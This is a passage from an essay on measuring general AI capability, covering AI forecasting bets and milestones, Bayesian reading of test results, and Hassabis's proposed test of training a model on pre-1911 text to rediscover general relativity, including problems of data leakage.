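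Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count may be stricter than its terms. The judges are to decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has attempted it. Converting proofs looks close to meeting that standard. The agreed version requires success on all 20 papers, which must come from different areas of mathematics and rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. AI systems have since helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a different but surely harder job. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to the video-game task, though "almost any new video game" covers far more than small puzzles on a grid.

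Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general ability. Fewer than eight would be weak evidence against it, because reaching eight requires at least two of the top-level tasks, and most people couldn't do any of those. A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass, but a hard test can reverse this. Suppose again that 300 systems in 1,000 have some ability, but only 30% of them pass the test, along with 1% of the others. A pass then raises the probability that a system has the ability from 30% to 93%, while a failure lowers it only to 23%.

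In an early snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On the same page, they gave a 90% chance that AI would convert arbitrary proofs before 2030. They evidently thought Brundage was wrong more about the date than about what AI could eventually do.

### Questions with written rules

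Forecasters have to choose between rules that are easy to apply and rules that measure what they care about. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu chose milestones that are easy to check. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction-market question, they offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would happen by the start of 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every part of MMLU, a broad exam, and a training run on $1 billion worth of hardware. The market gave them an 8% chance of winning. Reaching or missing such milestones is weak evidence about whether a system can cope with something new.

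AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) came closer to the ability itself. One task was to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. The rules allowed the system to train on other games, which settled in advance a question that is still open about Astra's score. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the description, because its games aren't a random selection of computer games, but the 2016 task would still be a good test.

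Another of the 2016 tasks was to prove publishable theorems routinely and without help, "including generating the theorems to prove". AI mathematics in 2026 meets much of the first part but not the second, because people had already posed the problems. If the task had left out the quoted words, forecasters would now be arguing about whether a system had to generate the theorems itself.

Giving each task a probability lets readers judge the forecaster as well as the AI. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, including games, video and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. If those percentages are right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, though with only ten tasks luck could easily change the result. One of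 the easier tasks is to play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only general-purpose software around the model. That wording avoids a dispute over harnesses like the one about ARC-AGI-3.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed testing a system's originality by training it only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said a system that could do this would be AGI.

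One of his own researchers, Zahavy (2026), argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't do this. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, from induction, which generalizes a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something puzzling, as Einstein did with very little data. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of making the leap to them. If a language model passed the 1911 test, he would be wrong.

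The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, so researchers have to train a new model on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. The model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, perhaps from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books.

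Even a small leak can make a success weak evidence of capability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is capable of such a discovery, and that a capable system would succeed half the time. If leaked text gives an incapable system a 5% chance of producing the theory, a success raises the probability that the system is capable from 1% to only 9%. If leaked text gives an incapable system a 0.1% chance, a success raises that probability to 83%.

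Researchers therefore need to measure leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested old-text models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff is a sign of leakage. The paper also measured how improbable descriptions of the events were according to each model. Improbability should be higher for events after the cutoff, and it began to rise around that date.

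The discoveries so far are slight. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. It mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding physics in the style of its sources.

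Levine and colleagues ran a more modest test of whether their model could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s, from a few examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples, though performance improved slowly with model size. This is a little evidence of learning in a new domain, and it is less likely than most such evidence to be explained by the training data, since the model was trained on text from before 1931 and hardly any of that could have prepared it for Python.

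A failure on the 1911 test would mean little at present. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Nobody would expect a model of that level to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, so its failure to discover relativity would be almost no evidence of what Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could do with modern training data.

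A clean pass would be strong evidence that AI can produce a deep new theory. It wouldn't by itself make the system AGI, contrary to what Hassabis suggested, because a system that is brilliant at physics might still be unable to learn an ordinary job. The testers would also have helped the system by choosing gravity and 1911, since those choices reveal that there is a great discovery to be made there. Hla went further and gave his model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, from which Einstein developed much of general relativity.

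Open problems like those that AI solved in 2026 have the advantage that the answer can't leak, because nobody knows it yet. A version of Hassabis's test without leaks would require a system to choose its own question in today's physics and propose a theory that no one has thought of. Physicists might then need years of experiments to find out whether it had passed.
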